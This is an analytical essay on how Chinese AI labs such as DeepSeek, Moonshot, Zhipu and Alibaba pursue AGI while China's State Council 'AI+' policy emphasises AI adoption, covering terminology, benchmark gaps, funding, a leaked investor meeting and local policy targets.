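# Chinese AI labs that aim at AGI and a state that asks for AI applications

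## The labs, the state and the two meanings of "AGI" in China

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The founders of several Chinese AI companies say openly that they are trying to build it. The Chinese government also makes AI a high priority, but its main programme, the AI+ initiative of August 2025, aims to get factories, schools, hospitals and laboratories to use AI. Policy analysts call this diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into everyday use.

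Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English letters in a Chinese sentence. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) describes the company's products as secondary outcomes of that research. Chan (2026) points out in *Does China care about AGI?* that the AI+ initiative makes no direct reference to AGI. The timelines in Chinese policy documents concern adoption. Either aim could be met without the other, since a lab could reach AGI with hardly any customers and a province could meet an adoption target with last year's model.

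Definitions of AGI differ. According to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba, requires only human-level general cognitive abilities. He uses a separate term, artificial superintelligence (ASI), for AI that surpasses human intelligence and improves itself from one version to the next; other writers use it for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Zhu Song-Chun heads the state-run Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reports that his standard for AGI is a system that can take on an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on values instead of being driven passively by data. A language model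 could get the top score on every benchmark without meeting that last requirement.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. Training and running it takes compute, meaning chips and time on them. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, modify and run it on their own machines. Most leading Chinese labs release their models this way, while most top US labs keep their weights private and sell access, as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes.

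### One phrase, two translations

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters are the ordinary word for artificial intelligence. The first two, *tongyong*, mean "general" or "for general use", and also begin the Chinese term for "general-purpose large model". The Chinese term for AGI can therefore mean either "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a mind like ours, or "general-purpose AI", which fairly describes any good chatbot, and a translator into English has to choose between them.

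Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the interview with Zhu, and a translator's note in Yuan gives both renderings. The translator chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers who use the phrase usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. That is a sensible default, but it leaves out Zhu's ambition to model human cognition. He argues in the same interview that general AI must align with human logical thinking.

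The closest thing to an official definition dates from 2023. The readout of a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, used the term "general AI", and the party newspaper *People's Daily* then explained it. In Chan's translation, the newspaper says that specialised AI completes specific tasks with a particular set of algorithms, while general AI, "also known as strong AI", generalises as a person does. It takes in text, images and speech, and applies what it has learned to new tasks.

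Chan takes "general" here to mean "not specialised". The structure of the passage supports his reading, as does the example, which a current multimodal model more or less satisfies. But "strong AI" is an old name for machines with minds like people's, and the passage compares AI with a person throughout. The headline, 重视通用人工智能发展, can reasonably be translated as either "Focusing on General AI Development", which sounds like routine industrial policy, or "Taking AGI Development Seriously", which sounds like a declaration of intent.

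Local documents show the opposite risk, that of reading too much into the term. In 2023 the Beijing municipal government issued measures to promote the innovative development of 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"). Translating this as "AGI" suggests that the city has an AGI programme, but the measures offer general support for computing infrastructure, data, foundation models and applications. Chan finds that they hardly differ from ordinary AI policy.

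Specialists have disagreed for years about what "AGI" means in China, sometimes within one institution. A CSET study of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 starts from the claim that China announced its intent to create AGI in its 2017 national AI plan. Chan finds one passing mention of AGI in that plan, about research on mathematical models and theories. An earlier CSET study (2022) avoided "AGI" as ambiguous and used "general AI" throughout, but the subtitle of *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) uses the full phrase "artificial general intelligence".

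The dispute has become harder to settle by citing how the term was used in the past. Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions 通用人工智能 and general-purpose large models as separate things. If the phrase meant only "general-purpose AI", it would be odd to list it apart from the general-purpose models that already exist.

### The companies

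*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the United States as having three frontier champions and China as having a rotating cast of dozens. Seven of the Chinese companies come up often in arguments about AGI. Fortune (2026) and *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) report on the start-ups' ownership and funding. The ranks are from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on 8 December 2026, as reported by the Chinese business site Huxiu in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

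- DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang runs. It raised outside money for the first time in mid-2026, $7.4 billion, partly from a state fund that received voting rights. Its V4.1 Flash ranks outside the top twenty.
- Moonshot AI, a private company in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 it was close to finishing a funding round at a valuation of just over $30 billion and was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks 13th.
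- Zhipu, which also goes by Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has traded on the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026. GLM-5.4 ranks 16th.
- MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in the same month. Its M4, released on 3 December, ranks 12th, the highest position of any Chinese model.
- Alibaba, a publicly traded group, develops the Qwen models alongside its shopping and cloud businesses. Qwen4 Max ranks 15th.
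- ByteDance, the private company behind Douyin and TikTok, makes the chatbot Doubao. Its model team, Seed, has several times DeepSeek's compute.
- Tencent, the publicly traded owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models and holds non-voting shares in DeepSeek. It hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist. Hunyuan HY4 ranks outside the top twenty.

The ranking of Chinese labs changes fast. In January 2026 the three Chinese models in the world's top ten came from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. MiniMax's M4 now scores 47 on the current index, compared with 19 for its previous model, M3, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). DeepSeek, the lab foreigners most associate with Chinese AGI, is currently some way behind the strongest on this measure.

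### The distance to the US frontier

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the top ten places on the index. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, the tenth-placed model has 51, and the two best Chinese models, MiniMax-M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, each have 47. Huxiu compares the 18-point gap between the leader and the best Chinese models with a gap of only four points in January.

Those two numbers should not be compared directly, because the index changed in between. As late as July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world, three points behind the leader. On 27 October, the firm introduced a new version of the index. It raised the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers from 45% to 60%, which makes it harder to train models specifically for the tests, and gave 55% of the total to complex tasks that a model must complete on its own. Artificial Analysis'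 *MiniMax-M4* page lists the nine tests that now make up the score, including coding and scientific research.

On the new version, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 within about six weeks, as the best US score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. The widening since October is therefore real, but it is unclear how much of the apparent jump before that came from the change of test. Still, the new test exposed a real weakness. When it launched, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% on autonomous research, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

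Other evaluators measure the gap by how long ago a US lab had an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. The UK's AI Security Institute put the same model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*.

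Estimates of this kind shift sharply whenever a new model is released. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggested a lag of three to five months, and an Axios headline described China as erasing America's lead altogether. But a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, so any parity was uneven. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. A lag of roughly six to nine months seems a fair estimate for the end of 2026, and the trend since October has gone against China.

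Some sources report much smaller gaps. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, still gave "around 3 percent" in October. These figures measure differences in scores, not months of delay, and the differences shrink on any test that strong models mostly pass. Part of the gap also reflects whether models are open or closed more than which country they come from. *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026) notes that the eleven models above MiniMax-M4 are all closed. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models from any country have been four months behind the closed frontier since January.

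The gap between American and Chinese labs is widest in compute. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips by the end of the year. That is five times what ByteDance's Seed team has and more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. Chinese labs have long competed on price, but this no longer makes up for having less compute. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per test task, while MiniMax-M4 costs $1.74 per task and GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 and scores 42.

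### Who "Beijing" is

Foreign commentators tend to write "Beijing" for several bodies with different jobs. The Politburo, about two dozen senior party leaders under Xi Jinping, sets the general direction. It also holds study sessions at which outside experts lecture. Qian describes an April 2025 session at which Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher with his own theory of AGI, briefed Xi and his colleagues. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns priorities into national programmes such as AI+.

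Below the cabinet, the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, drafts much of the five-year plans. The National Data Administration, which answers to it, is trying to link the country's scattered data centres into one network. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy, and its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, published a report in January 2026 that discusses AGI by name. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund buys stakes in companies for the state and holds voting rights in DeepSeek.

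Cities and provinces have their own money and projects. Zhu's institute is in Beijing, Chongqing has an Institute for General AI, and several local governments pay for training grounds where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. Some of these bodies fund self-described AGI research, although the cabinet's flagship programme never uses the term. A quotation from "the Chinese government" about AGI therefore means little unless the reader knows which office it came from and which of the two meanings that office intended.

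Observers abroad often miss these distinctions. Chan describes a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington, shared by key Biden administration officials, according to which China would overturn the balance of power if it reached AGI first. That reasoning later became a main justification for US limits on exports of advanced AI chips. It assumes that China is one actor with one goal. An actor that combined Liang's ambition with the state's money and authority would be a formidable rival, but nobody has yet shown that one exists. The opposite error is to conclude from the AI+ documents alone that no one in China is trying to build AGI.

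## What the labs say they are building, and how they act on it

DeepSeek aimed at AGI before it had a product to sell. In May 2023 the hedge fund High-Flyer named its new AI company and said it would build "real human-level artificial intelligence", according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with Liang Wenfeng for the Chinese business outlet Waves. The fund wanted to investigate AGI itself as well as reproduce ChatGPT.

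In a second interview with Waves, in July 2024, Liang guessed that AGI might be two, five or ten years away. He named three bets on how to get there: mathematics and code, multimodality (models that handle images and sound as well as text), and language itself. High-Flyer was fully funding DeepSeek at the time, and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. The Low Down's *How DeepSeek raised its 50 billion yuan round* reports that when DeepSeek opened a funding round in 2026, the news surprised some investors, who had thought it never would. Liang explained to them what the money was for in an online meeting on 20 May.

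### The leaked record of the investor meeting

A transcript of that meeting, about 34,000 characters long, spread on Chinese social media in July. It covers three hours and 44 minutes, in which Liang spoke for two and a half hours and then took questions for about one. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026, South China Morning Post), and Bloomberg had not verified it when it published *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). However, an institutional investor in DeepSeek told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, which had obtained the record, that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

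That account comes from one unnamed investor, but other evidence agrees with it. A month before the leak, Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, quoted a source who said that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI at an online meeting in May, and that DeepSeek had no interest in anything that did not make its models more intelligent. People familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after the leak, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang. If the leak had been forged, DeepSeek would more likely have denied it.

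The exact wording is less reliable. Huxiu's version, *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026), opens with an editors' warning that software transcribed the speech, an AI system arranged the text without marking who was speaking, and names and numbers may be wrong. In one passage, an investor asks about catching up with what the transcript gives as "MILES" and "office". The Low Down's English translation of the questions and answers explains MILES as DeepSeek's own training framework. But the investor was asking what level a coding agent should reach, so the words are more likely garbled versions of Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models. If so, Liang answered that DeepSeek was fairly sure to catch up with Opus, but that matching Mythos was only a goal.

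The arguments in the transcript are safe to use, but individual figures need care. The moderator asked the investors not to pass on sensitive numbers, which suggests that Liang was speaking more frankly than he would in public, though he also wanted the investors' money.

### Liang's staircase to AGI

Liang told the investors that AI progresses like a staircase, with each step resting on the one below. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. In his view, this took models past the best humans at olympiad mathematics and programming, but the gains then stopped well short of AGI.

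Agents are the step for 2026. An agent uses tools and works through tasks with many stages, which requires chain-of-thought reasoning. Liang expects agents to reach a ceiling as well, where they solve every problem that agents can solve but still cannot replace an employee.

He explained the shortfall with an example from office life. He said current models already do better than people when given complete instructions and all the context, but in practice nobody can provide all of that. A new employee takes about two months to learn how a company works, and after that "ask Xiao Wang to come over" is a clear request. For the same task, a model's instructions have to include who Wang is, what Wang does, where to look and what to watch out for.

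The third step is therefore continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. Liang admitted that nobody has found a method that really works. DeepSeek has several ideas that look promising but has not made any of them work yet. He said the problem may need many techniques, and he gave no date for solving it. Asked how long AGI would take, he said Chinese labs could match foreign models in a year or two with the present approach, perhaps even in 2026, but that this would not be AGI.

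The next step is AI that speeds up AI research. Liang reasoned that a model that learns continually could do everything people can do, including developing its own successor. One investor conflated continual learning, a skill that a single model has, with "recursive improvement," a loop in which each model helps to build the next. Liang wants the skill early because it would make the loop much faster.

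Liang called this stage a singularity and then took the word back, since he expects a long and gradual process. "It has no critical point, but it is non-linear," he says in The Low Down's translation. For example, if AI speeds up research in proportion to the capability *C* it has already reached, then d*C*/d*t* = *kC* and capability grows exponentially. The curve keeps getting steeper but has no critical point. With stronger feedback, such as d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², capability would reach infinity at a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity. Liang's description fits the exponential case, though he has no more data than anyone else on how strong the feedback is. If he is right, there will be no launch day on which a lab can announce AGI, and no obvious moment for a government to react.

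Embodied AI, meaning robots that do housework or look after the elderly, comes last in DeepSeek's priorities. Liang thinks it is unavoidable because most human needs are physical. He also thinks that building it now would take huge amounts of data and labour, and that models could do most of that work later. On this point, DeepSeek's priorities are nearly the opposite of those of the local governments that pay for robot training grounds.

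Liang said that people define AGI differently and that this did not stop DeepSeek from aiming at it. He came closest to a definition when he said he hopes AGI can build the next version of the model or, if it has robots, the next version of the robot. Unlike OpenAI's definition, this one does not depend on economic value, so a model could meet it before replacing any workers.

### Models for DeepSeek first, and what it leaves out

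Liang said that DeepSeek's models are meant first to be useful to DeepSeek itself. If a model makes the company's researchers more productive, they finish the next model sooner, and that model helps them more. He called this the fastest route to AGI, and he expects models that help his staff to be useful to other people too. For now the models only work alongside people, but he was "quite certain" that DeepSeek needs AI's help to build AGI.

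By that standard the company has a long way to go. In the autumn V4.1 Flash, from its cheaper line of models, trailed OpenAI badly in autonomous research, the skill Liang values most.

Liang also said that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" of AGI, which he said excludes 3D and video generation. He called video a good business but saw no connection between it and the upper limit of intelligence. At least for now, he also excluded world models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves. DeepSeek will build image understanding and search as components, but it doesn't consider them the core of the problem, so multimodality, one of Liang's three bets in 2024, is now a lower priority. Agents for finance or medicine can wait until general agents and coding agents are better. Liang hopes DeepSeek will never have to design chips.

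ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that nobody raised the dangers of AGI during the four-hour meeting, even though the plan's fourth step is a model that develops its own successors.

### Moonshot

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, speaks about AGI mainly to his staff and to other researchers. In a letter to employees on 31 December 2025, which Chinese media published, he set the goal of overtaking frontier companies such as Anthropic and becoming the world's leading AGI company. The letter also announced a $500 million funding round and said that Moonshot was in no hurry to go public. Yang had good reason to sound ambitious, because Zhipu and MiniMax were about to list in Hong Kong and his employees could see what a rival's shares might soon be worth.

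On 10 January 2026 he told researchers in Beijing that he planned to keep improving the Kimi models for another ten or twenty years. Unlike Liang in May, he brought up the risk that AGI could threaten humanity. He argued that giving up AGI would mean giving up a higher ceiling for civilisation.

Later that month Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, sat on a panel about the AI+ initiative at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The moderator, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, asked her what she thought of a policy that focuses on diffusion and does not mention AGI. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, Zhang praised the size of China's market and its openness to new technology, such as robotaxis. She added that job applicants at Moonshot now send personal websites built with AI coding tools. She did not mention AGI. Later she said that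 Moonshot had built models comparable to the best with 1% of the resources of other frontier labs.

This exchange is limited evidence, because the moderator had asked two questions at once and Zhang mostly answered the one about what helps or hinders adoption. Still, she had a clear opportunity to tell state television and a room full of investors that her company's goal went beyond the policy, and she chose to talk about markets and efficiency. A company can build towards AGI and sell into the AI+ programme at the same time, and Moonshot seems to emphasise whichever suits its audience.

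Moonshot's models are better evidence of its aims than its speeches. On its July 2026 launch page for Kimi K3, Moonshot says it had the world's largest open model for nine of the previous twelve months. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot says changes in design and training made it about two and a half times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. It acknowledges that K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot also says that late in development an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which means rewriting the low-level programs that run on AI chips to make them faster. The loop Liang described to his investors is therefore already working in a small way at a competitor. In October Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which has three trillion parameters (Deutscher, 2026, *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with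 3T parameters*).

### Zhipu and the AGI-Next summit

Zhipu grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Around the release of the GLM-4.6 model at the end of September 2025, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told reporters that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would probably still fall short in many others. His forecast was cautious even though he was preparing a stock market listing and a bolder one might have served him better.

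Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who co-founded the company, is more openly ambitious. When Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026, he wrote to staff that the year's research would cover new model architectures, more general reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and models that learn continually and improve themselves. The last of these matches the steps Liang laid out four months later. The letter indicated that Zhipu still meant to do basic research as a public company.

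Two days later Tang took part in the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, where Yang spoke about the next twenty years of Kimi. Tsinghua's foundation model laboratory and Zhipu organised the summit, and the speakers included Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent. AGI was the official subject and the audience was made up of researchers and students, so it took no courage to use the term there.

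The summit is useful evidence because the speakers were so pessimistic. Tang said the gap with the United States might be widening, because American labs keep their best work private. He said this in the same week as his company's listing, when optimism would have been worth a good deal of money to him. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said the American labs devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while serving customers uses up most of his own team's compute. The speakers evidently take the frontier seriously enough to measure themselves against it. Lin's remark also shows how a company can have a sincere research goal while using most of its chips to serve customers.

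### Alibaba and superintelligence

Alibaba, the largest of these companies, made the most ambitious claim. On 24 September 2025, Eddie Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that AGI was now certain and only a starting point on the way to artificial superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people's written knowledge, then assists people by acting in the world, and finally surpasses them by learning for itself. He said the last stage requires AI to connect to raw data from the physical world, whereas Liang expects self-improvement to come before robots.

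The speech was also a sales pitch to an audience made up largely of customers and developers. Alibaba runs China's biggest cloud, so it stands to profit if superintelligence requires enormous computing power. Wu said the company would add to its existing plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years in cloud and AI infrastructure. Its Hong Kong shares rose by about 9% that day, though news of a partnership with Nvidia may have contributed.

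People lower in the company talk differently. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026, Liu Dayiheng, who heads the Qwen language models, spoke about open-source software. Liu argued that it keeps prices down, protects customers' data, and helps with minority languages and unusual chips, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026). Liu's division is called Alibaba Token Hub, after the units in which AI companies bill their customers.

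In the same session, DeepSeek research engineer Gao Xi said the company had released its inference software, which runs its models for customers, to help AGI arrive sooner. "When AGI arrives, you won’t care which firm develops it," he added. The Chinese government hosts the Wuzhen conference, so DeepSeek's staff are evidently willing to discuss AGI publicly at a state event.

### Companies that avoid the word

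Tencent's public position is closer to the government's. At Davos its cloud chief, Dowson Tong, said that people tend to imagine "one big supersystem" and call it AGI, whereas in reality many different models serve different purposes. He sells access to other companies' models as well as Tencent's own, so he benefits when customers use many models. But Tencent also hired Yao, who argued at AGI-Next that models had already begun to learn on their own and that the change would be gradual.

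Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away and urged the industry to concentrate on applications. Baidu had trained large models earlier than most of its Chinese competitors, so scepticism about AGI also comes from companies that can build such models.

### Is it only talk?

There is a good case that "AGI" is mainly a tool for hiring and fundraising, and some of the evidence comes from Liang himself. He told the investors that the vision of AGI attracts talented people and holds them together, giving DeepSeek an advantage over rivals whose goal is to serve customers. Keeping the team together is his only non-negotiable interest. He added that the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of losing people, because staff now hold valuable options. Outside investment puts a price on those options, so fundraising was also a way of keeping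 staff.

Companies also have a financial incentive to promise AGI. The stock market valued Zhipu at $95 billion in mid-June 2026, by Jiang's figures, although its 2024 revenue was only about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million). Investors at that price are paying for something that does not exist yet. AGI is also safe to promise, since the companies don't have to agree on a definition and hardly any will give a date. Some that made the promise have backed out. 01.AI, which Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023 with the slogan of making AGI accessible to everyone, gave up training the largest models in early 2025.

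A lab's stated goal of building AGI can be sincere even if stating it is also useful to the lab. DeepSeek announced its goal in 2023, when it had no outside investors to impress. It did need researchers, but people who join a company to build AGI can see whether it is trying, and many have offers from competitors. A founder who recruits people to build AGI and then builds shopping assistants will lose them, so stating the goal commits him to it to some extent. This hardly applies to Alibaba, whose employees and shareholders have plenty of other reasons to stay.

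Economists would distinguish the companies' stated intent from their revealed intent by looking at what they give up. Research budgets are a poor guide to this. Liang said that work on continual learning needs few chips and no permanent team, only a lot of people thinking about the problem. His staff compare it to a lucky dip, because anyone can try and nobody knows who will succeed. A lab that was serious about the next step could therefore have nearly the same accounts as one that was pretending. Coding agents do not settle the question either, because they are both one of Liang's steps toward AGI and the product that business customers most want to buy.

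How employees spend their time is better evidence of a lab's aims. DeepSeek tries to keep assigned work below half of each employee's hours, lets them choose their own projects for the rest, and sets no performance targets. Liang said that a few people maintain the paid service and that the company has no sales staff. A company trying to maximise sales would not organise itself this way. But he also said that half of the core researchers were labelling data, preparing the examples from which models learn. That work improves the current generation of models but has no obvious benefit for continual learning.

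The labs differ more in how they treat consumer products. DeepSeek made little effort to keep the new users it gained when its chatbot suddenly became famous in early 2025, and ChinaTalk notes that it even considered closing its consumer products. It kept them because the users would not leave. Moonshot stopped pushing to win chatbot users after DeepSeek's breakthrough and bet on open models, according to 헤럴드경제's *애플·구글도 못 품은 34세 中천재…록밴드 노래서 이름 딴 ‘문샷AI’로 판 흔들었다* (2026), a Korean newspaper profile of Yang. This is weaker evidence of principle than DeepSeek's behavior, since Moonshot was already losing the competition for users. Alibaba, by contrast, spent 3 billion yuan on a promotion for its Qwen app at the Lunar New Year in 2026.

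Zhipu's accounts could fit either a lab pursuing AGI or a company selling applications. In 2024 it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development, seven times its revenue, which is hard to explain if it only wanted to sell its current models. But about 85% of its revenue came from installing models on customers' premises, the kind of business the AI+ initiative encourages. Liang, whose company DeepSeek competes with Zhipu, told his investors that Zhipu's decision to publish its models felt forced, whereas DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start.

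A stock listing is ambiguous evidence of a lab's aims, because public shareholders usually want revenue but also provide money for chips. Moonshot was in no hurry to list in December but was reportedly preparing to by July. Fan and Li report that DeepSeek had also started preparations and might have filed in 2026, but according to ChinaTalk, Liang pushed the plans back after the leak. In May, an investor had asked him how he would balance pure research against market demands. He replied that DeepSeek could have both, and that if progress stopped altogether, selling access to its models could support a listed company.

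Liang has committed the most money of anyone discussed here. He put about 20 billion yuan of his own into DeepSeek's first funding round, which raised 50 billion yuan, and his investment also helps him keep control of the company's direction. He said he would happily spend the whole round on chips within six months if he could find them at a reasonable price. Even that would not let DeepSeek train a model as large as the biggest American ones, he said, because the training run alone would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting any used for research.

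Liang's pricing is the best test of his restraint, because he told the investors exactly what he meant by it. DeepSeek charged enough to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months. At that rate, a server that lasts five years earns back six times its price, which appears to be the source of Liang's "sixfold" profit figure. One investor at the meeting said this was rather a lot. But Liang also said that customers would use almost as much if he doubled the price, so DeepSeek was giving up nearly half the revenue it could have had.

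Since then DeepSeek has forgone less revenue. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that its annualised revenue rose from $12 million at the end of 2025 to $500 million in August 2026 and $1 billion in September, helped by price increases in late summer. The increases may simply reflect a shortage of chips, but they are also the clearest case so far of DeepSeek taking money that Liang had said it could do without. In May he told the investors that a billion dollars a year would cover all of the company's costs, including research. If Sacra is right, DeepSeek no longer needs to chase revenue to survive, so any further growth in its sales operation will be by choice.

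## What state policy asks for

In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, sent every province and ministry a directive on what it wants from AI, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Such directives are called "opinions", and they state a higher body's aims while leaving most of the methods to the bodies below. This one has aims that extend to 2035 and puts the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, in charge of coordination. Its first half covers six areas in which the State Council wants people to use AI.

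- Science and technology: researchers should use AI to make discoveries sooner and turn them into products faster. This includes philosophers and social scientists, who should also study what AI does to human judgement.
- Industry: factories, farms and service companies should build AI into design, production and management, down to crop breeding and agricultural drones.
- Consumption: companies should sell more AI devices and services, including digital assistants and companionship apps.
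- Wellbeing: AI should help to teach, diagnose patients and look after children and the elderly, and take on dangerous jobs or jobs that lack workers.
- Governance: officials should use AI for city services, disaster warnings, policing, control of online information and environmental monitoring.
- Global cooperation: China should push for open-source AI, help poorer countries to build up their own capabilities, and back the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance.

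"AI+ science and technology" means using AI to do science. The State Council covers research on AI itself in the second half of the document, which lists eight kinds of support: models, data, compute, a better environment for building applications, open-source software, trained people, money and law, and security.

Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the translation. In the four-sentence paragraph on models, the State Council asks for basic research in AI theory, work on several technical routes at once, and new model architectures. It also asks for more efficient ways to train and run models, better handling of complex tasks, and a system for evaluating what models can do. These requests would cover most of the work Liang Wenfeng's researchers do at DeepSeek, including continual learning, although the State Council doesn't name any of that work as a goal.

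The other kinds of state support would appeal more to a frontier lab. The State Council wants better AI chips, very large computing clusters and investors who will wait for their returns. It encourages young researchers to explore the "uncharted territories" of AI. It also endorses stock options as a way for companies to keep talented staff, and DeepSeek now uses them for this purpose.

The targets with deadlines cover the use of AI, the growth of AI industries and AI's role in government, not how capable Chinese models should become. The State Council also expects demand for new applications to lead to research breakthroughs. Liang plans to work in the opposite order, developing general capability first and agents for finance or medicine later.

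### What counts towards 70%

The only two numerical targets are for the uptake of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents", which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society, a target too vague to check.

The State Council doesn't define the uptake rate in its 70% target. The rate could be a share of people, households, companies or devices sold, and it is also unclear whether someone who owns an AI phone but never uses its AI features counts. The target combines devices people buy with agents, which are software. The State Council's examples of devices are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home equipment and wearables. The list of products is open-ended, because the Chinese text covers devices, agents "and the like" (等), a phrase the English translation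 omits.

These choices could make the target trivial or nearly impossible. If people replace their phones every three years, at an even rate, and every phone sold since August 2025 counts as a new-generation device, 78% of phone owners would have one by the end of 2027, 28 months later. China would then have passed its 70% target without any government action. If the rate instead meant the share of companies that have handed real work to agents, 70% by 2027 would be very hard to reach.

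Later policy has favoured devices. In June 2026, National Business Daily reported on a plan for "AI+ consumption" from the Ministry of Commerce and seven other departments. The departments want companies to release new AI phones, computers and televisions and to promote smart kitchens and smart lighting. A household can adopt all of these without using a frontier model.

### From a percentage to a city's list

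The ministries turned the State Council's aims into numerical targets. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a translation of the policy for factories, calls for manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models by 2027. Other targets for that year include 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 1,000 companies for others to copy, and 500 "typical application scenarios". In Chinese policy, a scenario is a particular situation in which someone uses AI, such as checking parts for faults on a production line.

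The targets for energy are smaller. The National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025) asks for at least five specialised models in industries such as coal, oil and power generation by 2027, along with ten or more demonstration projects and 100 technical standards. It also covers 100 scenarios in which the two agencies promise only to explore ways of using AI. By 2030 they want China's AI for energy to be generally at a world-leading level, but this ambition to lead in AI is limited to its use in one industry.

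*重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the Chongqing government's (重庆市人民政府) AI plan for the five years to 2030, shows how national policy is taken up at the provincial level. Chongqing is a south-western municipality with the rank of a province. The plan came out on 31 July 2026 and has 13 indicators.

| Indicator | 2025 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI innovation platforms | 53 | 100 |
| Incubator communities | 2 | 10 |
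| Leading AI scientists and engineers | 15 | 50 |
| AI compute the city can allocate (petaflops) | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| "Trusted data spaces" for sharing data | 4 | 15 |
| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 |
| Combined "AI+" scenarios | 30 | 200 |
| Uptake of new AI terminals, agents and the like | no figure | 90% |
| Core industries of the intelligent economy | no figure | 250 billion yuan |
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 |
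| International conferences and exhibitions | 3 | 6 |
| Illegal information in training data | no figure | at most 5% |
| Model output that passes content checks | no figure | at least 90% |

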